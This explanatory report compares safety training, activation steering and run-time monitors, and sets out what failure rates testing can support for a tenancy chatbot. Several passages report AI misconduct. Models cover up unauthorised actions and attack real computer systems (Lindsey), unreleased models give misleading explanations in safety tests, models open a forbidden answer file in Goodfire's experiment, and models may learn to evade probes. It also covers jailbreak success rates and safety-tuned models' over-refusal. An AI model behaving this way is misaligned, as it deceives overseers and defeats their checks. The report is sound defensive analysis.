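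Both training and steering can cause unwanted changes well beyond the behaviour they target. In emergent misalignment, narrow training, for example on insecure code, leads a model to misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the same effect in steered models. In the pairs of replies it prints, a version of Qwen3.5-27B fine-tuned on insecure code refuses a request, while the steered original gives a harmful answer. The researchers selected these examples to illustrate that contrast, so the pairs show that steering can cause broad misbehaviour but not which method causes it more often.

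### Where trained safety breaks down

Training has weaknesses even when nobody updates the model. Researchers at North Carolina State University have proposed the superficial safety alignment hypothesis, which holds that a safety-trained model classifies each request as safe or unsafe at the start of its response, then either answers or declines.

A model that decides only once whether to refuse has no chance to correct a mistake. Suppose it wrongly starts to answer 1% of harmful requests. It would finish every one of those replies, whereas if it had an even chance of stopping after each sentence, only about one in five hundred of them would reach ten sentences. Two experiments from earlier in this report fit the hypothesis, because steering a single token at the end of the prompt or the start of the reply was enough to make a model refuse throughout. Steering a single token the other way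 could presumably make a model comply throughout.

For the lettings site, a model that decides whether to refuse only at the first word may also decide too early, because it has no later chance to stop. A tenant writes, for example, that the flat has mould and asks whom to tell. The request is harmless, and so is the start of the reply, which gives the repairs number. The legal advice comes in the fourth sentence, when the model adds that the tenant could withhold rent.

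The NC State researchers also found neurons that are critical to the decision. Keeping those neurons' weights fixed during later fine-tuning let a model learn a new subject without losing its safety behaviour. This is a training method for addressing the losses that Guan and colleagues measured, though the two groups did not test the same models and attacks.

Training can also make a model too cautious. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that safety-tuned models tend to refuse too many requests, particularly in work such as analysing malware, where harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones. Requests for advice on a tenancy resemble requests for advice on a tenancy dispute about as closely.

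Unlearning methods try to make a model forget a subject, rather than train it to decline requests about it. They change the model's weights until it performs badly on that subject and normally on everything else. Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models whose developers had tried to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks. The models scored close to chance on a standard test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), a Spanish-language news report on the study.

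The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions the original model had got right. These models still had the knowledge, but the standard test had measured whether they would produce the answer.

The unlearning methods that scored best on the standard test worked like a switch. After unlearning, certain neurons were 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity and stayed weak on other text. Their activity added noise that stopped the model from calculating the answer correctly. In some of the models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back, while restoring random neurons had almost no effect. With other methods, including gradient ascent, the model still seemed to work out the answer in its middle layers and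 then suppress it near the end. Those methods also made the model worse at handling unrelated text.

The switch closely resembles the gated edit that Lee and colleagues built by hand, in which a condition detects the subject and a vector then disrupts the reply. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that depends on context. So some apparent forgetting is, in effect, a steering edit that training has written into the weights. This edit is harder to switch off than a setting in the serving software, and a tenant at a chat window cannot restore the neurons. But it shares steering's basic limitation, since a question that doesn't trigger the neurons may get the old answer.

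The study did not test whether the surviving knowledge could help anyone carry out an attack, and it covered public research models, not Anthropic's commercial ones. Shone and Dunlap doubt that later training can remove such a subject completely. Knowledge about it connects to other subjects, so a method that erased it would also remove some related knowledge and might score worse on today's tests.

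The behaviour of the most capable models is a broader reason not to treat training as a guarantee. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), describing his team's work at Anthropic, acknowledges that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Companies have given these models a great deal of safety training. Lindsey adds that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the output may miss problems. He therefore wants more monitoring of hidden states.

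IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays a further claim from the news site Axios that some unreleased models at the two companies concealed how they reached their answers, or gave misleading explanations, during safety tests. The sources are anonymous, and neither company confirmed the details in the article. If the claim is right, it affects steering as much as training, because a steered model's failure rate also comes from tests, and a model that behaves better in tests than in use will look safer than it is. None of these incidents shows that steering would have prevented the behaviour.

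### The two approaches side by side

An engineer can change a model's behaviour by training a small add-on, or a single layer as in *Just Enough Shifts* (2025), and leaving the rest of the model alone. People who develop steering methods often exaggerate how much work training takes. *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (2025), which proposes a steering method, describes fine-tuning as expensive, slow and in need of full retraining whenever a new safety requirement arises, but that is true of only some training.

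| | Training-time alignment | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of effect | DPO cut AIM attacks by 93% in tests by Guan and colleagues | The best steering method cut them by 25% in the same tests |
| Cost | Needs examples and computing time for each change, then adds nothing to each reply if the weights absorb the change | A fixed direction costs little; learned edits need training and can slow every reply |
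| Speed of change | Takes effect after training | Takes effect at the next reply, once someone has a direction |
| Reversibility | The operator restores the old weights or removes the add-on | The operator sets the strength to zero |
| Side effects | Over-refusal, spread to other subjects, loss of safety after later fine-tuning | Over-refusal, poorer text, weaker resistance to jailbreaks, and also loss of safety after later fine-tuning |
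| Inspection | The change may be spread over billions of weights | An engineer can state a fixed edit exactly, though not its effect on the text |
| Access | Needs the weights or a provider's fine-tuning service | Needs the hidden states during generation |

The difference in speed is smaller than it appears in the table. Steering saves training time, but the lettings site would have to collect and judge thousands of new replies after either kind of change. Steering has an advantage in an emergency, when a weak fix now is better than waiting a week for a strong one, and when many customers with different rules share one model.

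The other clear advantage of steering is that its edits can be inspected, but this is easy to overvalue. Knowing exactly what an edit does to a hidden state is useful for finding faults and keeping records, but in the best comparison available, training stopped far more attacks than steering did. Training is also becoming less opaque. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals and used the differences to help find behaviours that the fine-tuning had introduced.

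### Combining training with control at run time

An operator can combine the two approaches. Guan and colleagues took the DPO-trained model of 14 billion parameters after its safety had decayed and added a probe that checked each finished reply. If the probe flagged a reply, the software replaced it with a refusal. The average success rate of the two jailbreaks fell from 50.0% to 4.2%, close to the 5.8% that DPO alone had achieved before the update. Over-refusal rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. Asking the model to rewrite the flagged reply worked equally well on this model, with over-refusal at 12.0%, but less reliably on others.

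This arrangement reads the hidden states without changing them. Steering harder in response to an alarm was less dependable than blocking, and at some alarm thresholds it made attacks more successful. Blocking therefore seems the better use of a probe for the lettings site, which could replace a flagged reply with a fixed message giving an advice centre's number.

A probe needs little extra computation if it reads hidden states that the model has already computed. Guan and colleagues estimated that a separate text-checking model, Qwen3Guard, needed roughly 760,000 times as much extra computation as their probe. Given a safe and an unsafe complete reply, the best probe ranked the unsafe one higher 98.2% of the time, compared with 99.6% for Qwen3Guard. In the blocking experiment, however, the probe read the hidden states of a larger model with 32 billion parameters, so the researchers had to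 run every finished conversation through that model first. The experiment therefore shows that blocking can repair decayed safety, but not that a probe can do this using only hidden states that have already been computed.

Other hybrids use internal signals while training the model. *Just Enough Shifts* presents ACTOR, which fine-tunes one layer to reduce over-refusal. Changing that layer also changes the model's refusal direction, so ACTOR keeps updating its estimate of the direction during training. A fixed direction can be sensitive to the data used to estimate it. When researchers estimated the direction for a competing steering method from a different dataset, the share of harmless requests the steered model answered fell from 86.4% to 63.9%.

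Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, has gone further and made a probe part of the reward. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment in which models solved mathematical puzzles with access to a file of answers they had been told not to open. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, so the models learned to open the file almost every time. Goodfire added a penalty whenever a probe detected cheating, and reports that cheating fell sharply. It has tried this only on models about one three-hundredth the size of the largest.

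The risk with this method is that training may lower the penalty by teaching the model to misbehave in a form that the probe does not detect. The probe would then show success and no longer be any use as a monitor. Detecting this would require a second check that was not used in training.

Training can also prepare a model to be controlled later. Guide Labs, for example, trained Steerling-8B to respond to injected concepts. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a different version from July 2026, in which pretraining confines knowledge with dangerous uses to particular modules that an operator can turn on or off. Shone and Dunlap similarly recommend keeping such knowledge separate from the start instead of unlearning it. This approach requires the developer to choose which subjects to separate before training begins, so the lettings site could use it only if the developer had chosen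 tenancy law.

*DIAL* avoids that restriction by training a control that accepts written instructions. It begins with the effect of an ordinary prompt. Adding "Do not give legal advice" changes the probabilities of the next token, and a technique called classifier-free guidance can soften or exaggerate the change:

π_α ∝ π_base^(1−α) × π_prompted^α

Here π_base is the probabilities without the instruction, π_prompted is the probabilities with it, and α is the adherence level. A level of 1 reproduces the prompt's effect. Suppose only "court" and "charity" could come next, and the instruction lowers the probability of "court" from 80% to 33%. Its odds fall from 4 to ½, a factor of eight. At level 2 they fall by the same factor again, to 1/16, a probability of about 6%. At level 0.5 the probability is 59%.

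Guidance requires running the model twice for every token. The researchers therefore trained a small adapter to imitate it in a single run, with the original weights frozen. During training, the steered model writes replies at random levels between 0.5 and 2, and the adapter learns to match the guided probabilities at each token. The training needs no example replies. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, it took about four hours on one high-end processor, compared with 19 hours for FLAS, and the steered model ran at 96% to 99% of its normal speed.

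At each token, the adapter produces a direction and a threshold, then makes the shortest edit that brings the hidden state up to the threshold. LiSeCo does the same, but the adapter can then rescale the result towards the state's original length, which breaks the guarantee. For example, if the direction is (0, 1), the threshold is 4 and the state is (3, 0), the shortest edit gives (3, 4). Restoring the original length of 3 turns this into (1.8, 2.4), which reaches only 2.4 along the direction.

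On AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, with 100 concepts that were absent from training, DIAL scored 1.036 at level 2, prompting scored 1.060, and the two together scored 1.218. FLAS scored 0.987, although it had narrowly beaten prompting in its developers' test on the same model. Prompting's lead over DIAL was clearer for instructions that a program can check, such as a required format. On Gemma, DIAL alone satisfied 53.8% of those prompts, prompting 72.8%, and the two together 76.9%. Adding DIAL at level 1 improved on prompting alone for five of the six models tested.

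One of the paper's illustrations is close to the lettings site's problem. With the instruction "Do not give investment advice", the replies range from a recommendation to buy, at a low level, to a refusal, at a high one. This is not a measured result, and the main tests include no users trying to defeat the instruction. The formula suggests that if a jailbreak made the model ignore the instruction completely, π_prompted would equal π_base and every level would give the same probabilities. DIAL learns to amplify a prompt's effect, so its training gives it nothing to amplify on messages where the prompt has no effect.

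## What can the operator of a deployed system promise?

None of these methods, alone or combined, comes with a proof about the system's finished replies. An operator who wants to promise something about them has to run the system on many messages, judge the replies and work out which failure rates the results rule out.

### What a clean test rules out

If the lettings site's system gave 3,000 replies without legal advice, the site could say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in 3,000 replies is (1 − p)^3000, which is 5% at p = 0.1% and smaller at any higher rate. More generally, the upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, because e^−3 is roughly 5%. This is called the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the formal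 result to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and calculates that a limit of 1% requires 299 prompts without a failure.

A failure rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 failures a day in a million daily conversations, even if each has only one reply. To lower the limit to one in a million, the site would need about three million trials without a failure. Small tests almost never reveal failures that rare. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a prompt that produces an unsafe reply once in a million attempts when the tester can run only about ten.

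One failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.16%. The operator can report that figure, or fix the fault and test again on new messages, but can't drop the failed message and report the other 2,999 trials as a test with no failures.

A test run with no failures is also weak evidence that a system has improved. Kaur compares failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. A run of 520 prompts, the size of a well-known safety benchmark, is only 1.3 times as likely to produce no failures at the lower rate. With 3,000 prompts, the ratio is 4.5. A skilled attack can provide more evidence than thousands of routine prompts if it usually breaks unsafe systems and rarely breaks safe ones. If it breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, it is nine times as likely to fail against a safe system. Kaur equates one such failed attack to about 4,400 ordinary prompts without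 a failure. The 90% and 10% figures are illustrative, and an operator would rarely know them for a real attack.

The limit also applies only to the kind of message in the sample. If 2% of the site's messages concern disputes, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 60 of them, and 60 replies without a failure are only enough to conclude that the failure rate on disputes is below about 5%. The site should therefore draw its sample from tenancy questions.

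Asking 300 questions ten times each is also no substitute for asking 3,000 different questions. The model may fail some questions every time, and testing 300 different questions can only limit the share of those to about 1%. Repetition does help show whether a particular question is risky. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict on a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict over 20 replies for only 92.5% of prompts.

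Published results of zero need the same care. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero results from several AI developers and finds that they count different things. An OpenAI result covers repeated attempts at one task, while an Anthropic result counts tasks, with 30 attempts at each. If a developer reports 0% without the underlying counts, it may have rounded a small rate down to zero.

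### Choosing the strength without fooling oneself

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that, in practice, engineers set the steering strength by ad hoc tuning. This can invalidate the rule of three. Suppose the site tests 14 strengths, the number used in AxBench, each on a separate set of 3,000 messages, and keeps one that produces no failures. Even if the true failure rate were 0.1% at every strength, there would be a 51% chance that at least one produced no failures. The 5% chance of error applies only if the site chose the strength before the test.

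The simplest remedy is to choose the steering strength on one set of messages and test it on another. Learn-then-Test lets the operator use the same messages for both. For each candidate strength, it starts from the hypothesis that the failure rate is above the limit, and it approves the strength only if the data reject that hypothesis. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that the procedure must keep the chance of approving even one bad candidate below a chosen level, such as 5%.

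One way to keep the chance of approving any bad strength to at most 5% is to divide the 5% among the 14 strengths, which raises the requirement from 3,000 clean trials per strength to about 5,600. Another way, which needs fewer trials, is to fix an order in advance, test each strength at the full 5% and stop at the first that fails. This procedure can approve a bad strength only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. *CARE* (2026), which describes a safety layer for medical summaries, uses this kind of ordered testing to limit omissions.

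When there are many candidates, correcting for their number can make a guarantee much weaker. *IntroConformal* (2026), on filtering false claims from the output of models that read images, considers up to 20,000 thresholds with 400 test prompts. A limit of 10% that holds for each threshold separately rises to 17% if it must hold for all of them at once.

Conformal risk control is a related method for settings that change the failure rate in only one direction. The alarm threshold on a monitor is one example, since a stricter threshold never catches fewer failures. The standard method doesn't suit steering strength, because a stronger edit can make the result worse. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, warns that it can fail arbitrarily badly in such cases and develops guarantees for them.

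Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply the method to such a monitor. A separate model scores the text as it grows, and an alarm sounds as soon as the score falls below a threshold. Suppose the lettings site has 99 replies that people have marked as legal advice, and wants to miss no more than 5% of such replies. The rule adds one imaginary miss to the count:

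(misses + 1) / (99 + 1) ≤ 5%

The site therefore picks the most lenient threshold that misses at most four of the 99. Counting the next reply as a fifth miss, because its result is still unknown, gives five in 100, or 5%. This 5% is an average over the sets of 99 replies the site might have collected, and an unlucky set would give a threshold that misses more. If the site wants 95% confidence in the threshold it actually uses, an exact binomial calculation allows only one miss among the 99.

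Such a threshold limits missed detections by accepting more false alarms, so a poor monitor will raise many of them. When Schirmer and colleagues limited false alarms instead, a general-purpose monitor caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations in one dataset. A monitor trained for a different dataset caught nearly all the harmful conversations in it.

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, bring conformal risk control closer to steering. Their software edits the choice of tokens and leaves the hidden states alone. At each step, a classifier predicts the chance that the finished reply will be safe if a given token comes next, and the software discards tokens for which that chance is below a threshold c. If the predictions were exact, the share of already safe replies that the filter disturbs would be at most

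c/(1 − c) × the average of (1 − p)/p

where p is the unfiltered model's chance of answering a prompt safely. With p = 0.9 for every prompt, the limit is 11% at c = 0.5 and 1.2% at c = 0.1. Real predictions are not exact, so Einbinder and colleagues choose c by conformal risk control on safe replies that they had set aside. This controls how often the filter interferes without need. It puts no limit on the harmful replies that remain.

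### Why the limit expires

All these calculations assume that future messages resemble the test messages and that the same system answers them. At least one of these assumptions fails if the site opens in another country, if tenants start sharing a prompt that bypasses the refusal, or if the provider updates the model. In the tests by Guan and colleagues, a harmless update roughly doubled the success of AIM attacks against their best steering method.

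To test what happens when the data change, Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, in tasks such as answering questions and extracting names. The error rate exceeded the promised limit in 14 of 16 transfers. All 16 were hard cases, because the model's own error rate on the new data was already above the limit. A monitor that was given the right answer after each case certified none of the 16, which suggests that an operator can detect the problem by continuing to label real replies. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) reports a stress test of a system that searches documents and uses tools, with a target risk of 8%. After the conditions changed, the risk was 20.6% with a threshold based only on final answers, but 6.6% with one based on the whole sequence of steps.

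Kotte also gives a check an operator can make before any calibration. If the system fails on a share μ of messages and the target failure rate is α, it has to withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its replies. A chatbot that gives legal advice in 5% of its replies to tenancy questions would have to withhold about 4% of those replies to reach 1%, even if it withheld only bad ones.

### Errors by the judge

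Someone also has to decide which replies count as failures. Suppose an automatic judge catches 90% of the replies that contain legal advice and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the judge will flag 1.09% of replies, about eleven times too many. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the standard correction, which comes from epidemiology:

true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

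The corrected failure rate here is (1.09% − 1%)/(90% − 1%), or 0.1%. But the site has to estimate the judge's error rates from replies that people have labelled. If the judge flags five of 500 clean replies, its false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%, so the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from zero to about 0.9%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes both sources of uncertainty. In one of its examples, about 200 labelled answers are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within a range of ten percentage points. That is useful for comparing chatbots but far too coarse to measure a failure rate of 0.1%. A worse judge makes the range wider. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites a result that the variance grows with the inverse square of the difference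 between the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, so halving that difference doubles the margin of error.

For rare failures, it is better to have people read every reply that the judge flags, which would be about 30 out of 3,000. This removes the false alarms but not the legal advice that the judge misses. If the judge catches 90% of the advice, a test that finds no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.11% instead of 0.1%, and if it catches only half, the limit is 0.2%. The site could show that the judge catches at least 95% by giving it 60 known examples of legal advice, all of which it would have to catch. The examples need to include unusual forms, such as a story about what somebody's sister did. With only 3,000 short replies, the site could instead have people read them all, which would take about 25 hours at 30 seconds each.

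### What the operator has to run

A tested limit is useful only if the deployed system is the one the operator tested, so steering needs a model version that doesn't change without notice. It also needs access to the model's hidden states. A business without that access can still prompt the model, check its replies and calibrate the checks because, as *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* notes, input and output filters work through an ordinary online interface.

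The operator should log each edit's direction, strength and layers, the model and software versions, and whether any gate opened. Without this log, nobody can tell whether a bad reply came from an edit that failed or one that never ran.

Checking also takes time, because a separate checking model has to process the text at every step. The writing model's own confidence in its words can be used without a second model, but Schirmer and colleagues found that it was a much weaker check. On mathematical problems, with about 30% false alarms, it caught around half of the wrong solutions, compared with over 90% for the separate model. If the site shows each word as the model writes it, the tenant may read some advice before the monitor flags it, so the site has to hold text back until the monitor has checked it.

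When the monitor raises an alarm, the software needs a fallback, either a fixed refusal or a transfer to a member of staff. The number of staff needed to handle transfers depends largely on how many alarms are false. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of conversations would send staff 20 a day at a site with 2,000 daily conversations, and 10,000 at a site with a million. More specific alarms might reduce the load. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* describes GAVEL, a research project that combines signals from inside the model into logical rules. A rule for the lettings site might require both "tenancy law" and "recommending an action", so that a question about rent wouldn't trigger it.

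### A documented case: Ramp Labs

Ramp Labs' public demonstration, Steer, shows how far ordinary engineering practice is from a promise backed by tests. Users choose a concept, such as expense management, and talk to a model that brings every subject back to it. The software builds the direction for each concept from about 70 pairs of sentences that differ only in topic.

Ramp Labs began with Qwen 2.5 7B, tuned three strengths on one concept and reused them for all the others. This didn't work because a strength that nudged the model towards one concept could ruin its text on another. When steered too strongly, Qwen switched to Mandarin. The team then moved to Gemma 3 27B, where Qwen's settings were far too strong, and ran a new search over eight choices of layers, five strengths, four concepts and eight prompts. A judge model scored all 1,280 replies.

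The chosen set of five layers produced no unusable replies at a strength of 0.75, the highest in the search. But the search produced only 32 replies with that combination, so by the rule of three its true rate of unusable replies could be as high as 9%. That figure is optimistic, because the team picked those layers based on the same replies. The "strong" setting that users can select has a strength of 1.0, which is above the tested range.

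These limits are acceptable in a demonstration, and Ramp Labs is open about them. It calls Steer an experimental project that earns no revenue, says it ran the search to pick a practical default, and warns against treating the results as general properties of the models. It gives no failure rate and doesn't claim that steering can keep a subject out of the text. An operator who copied its settings would still have to do all the testing.

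### Telling users about the edit

Users and outside auditors usually can't see that a company is steering its model. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves that in general they can't detect it from the replies alone. Suppose a model gives "court" a probability of 80%, and an edit to the logits lowers that to 33%. Another model could have learned to give 33% without any edit, and the two would produce identical text. The proof works for any set of probabilities, because an operator can add the logarithm of the ratio between the wanted and the original probability to each token's logit. It assumes the operator can adjust every logit freely at each step. Steering with a single fixed direction is much less flexible, so an auditor with a copy of the original model might be able to detect it.

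Auditing the model is therefore not enough to audit the service. Camargo worries mainly about hidden influence, such as an assistant that slightly favours a sponsor's products in advice that looks neutral. The lettings site could make its assistant favour the site's own deposit insurance in this way. Camargo presents no evidence that any major provider does this, and describes the paper as conceptual.

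He proposes that operators publish a deployment manifest, a list of digital fingerprints of the model and its hidden instructions, steering edits and sampling settings. Secure hardware would sign the fingerprints, and a tamper-evident log would record each change. Authorised auditors could then check that the system in service is the one that was evaluated, without the operator revealing its methods to competitors. The fingerprints would show which edit ran, but people would still have to decide whether it was acceptable.

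The lettings site has a simpler reason to disclose. A tenant who asks about a deposit and hears only about viewings may conclude that nothing can be done. One sentence saying that the chatbot doesn't deal with legal questions and naming someone who does would prevent that.

The law requires less precision than the statistics can provide. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust to an appropriate level throughout their life, and providers must state the accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but the article sets no numerical failure rate. A chatbot that arranges viewings and takes repair reports is probably not among the high-risk uses the Act lists. The Act's duties take effect in stages, so an operator has to check which ones already apply. Article 5 bans some manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause harm, though Camargo thinks undisclosed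 steering would not automatically violate it.

### Two promises for the tenancy chatbot

If the lettings site ran the test and found no failures, it could publish this:

> We randomly selected 3,000 tenancy questions from last month's customer messages, each from a different conversation, and asked the current version of our chatbot each question once. Housing solicitors read every reply and found no legal advice. We are 95% confident that, for questions like these, fewer than one reply in 1,000 would contain legal advice. We will repeat the test every month with new questions, and before we change the model, its instructions or its settings.

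Steering alone would probably fail that test. Even the best-scoring method on AxBench failed outright on at least one answer in ten, although the task there was to insert a concept. The site would probably also need a trained model and a monitor that replaces flagged replies. Everything would have to be switched on during the test. The promise would then cover the whole system, but still only for ordinary customers.

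The evidence can't support this promise:

> We have switched off tenancy law inside our chatbot, so it cannot give you legal advice.

The first half may be true as a guarantee about what the edit does to one labelled concept. The second half is a guarantee about the text the model produces in response to any message anyone could send. No proof shows that the first guarantee implies the second, and testing can't fill the gap, because even a large number of trials without a failure can only show that failures are rare, not that they are impossible.
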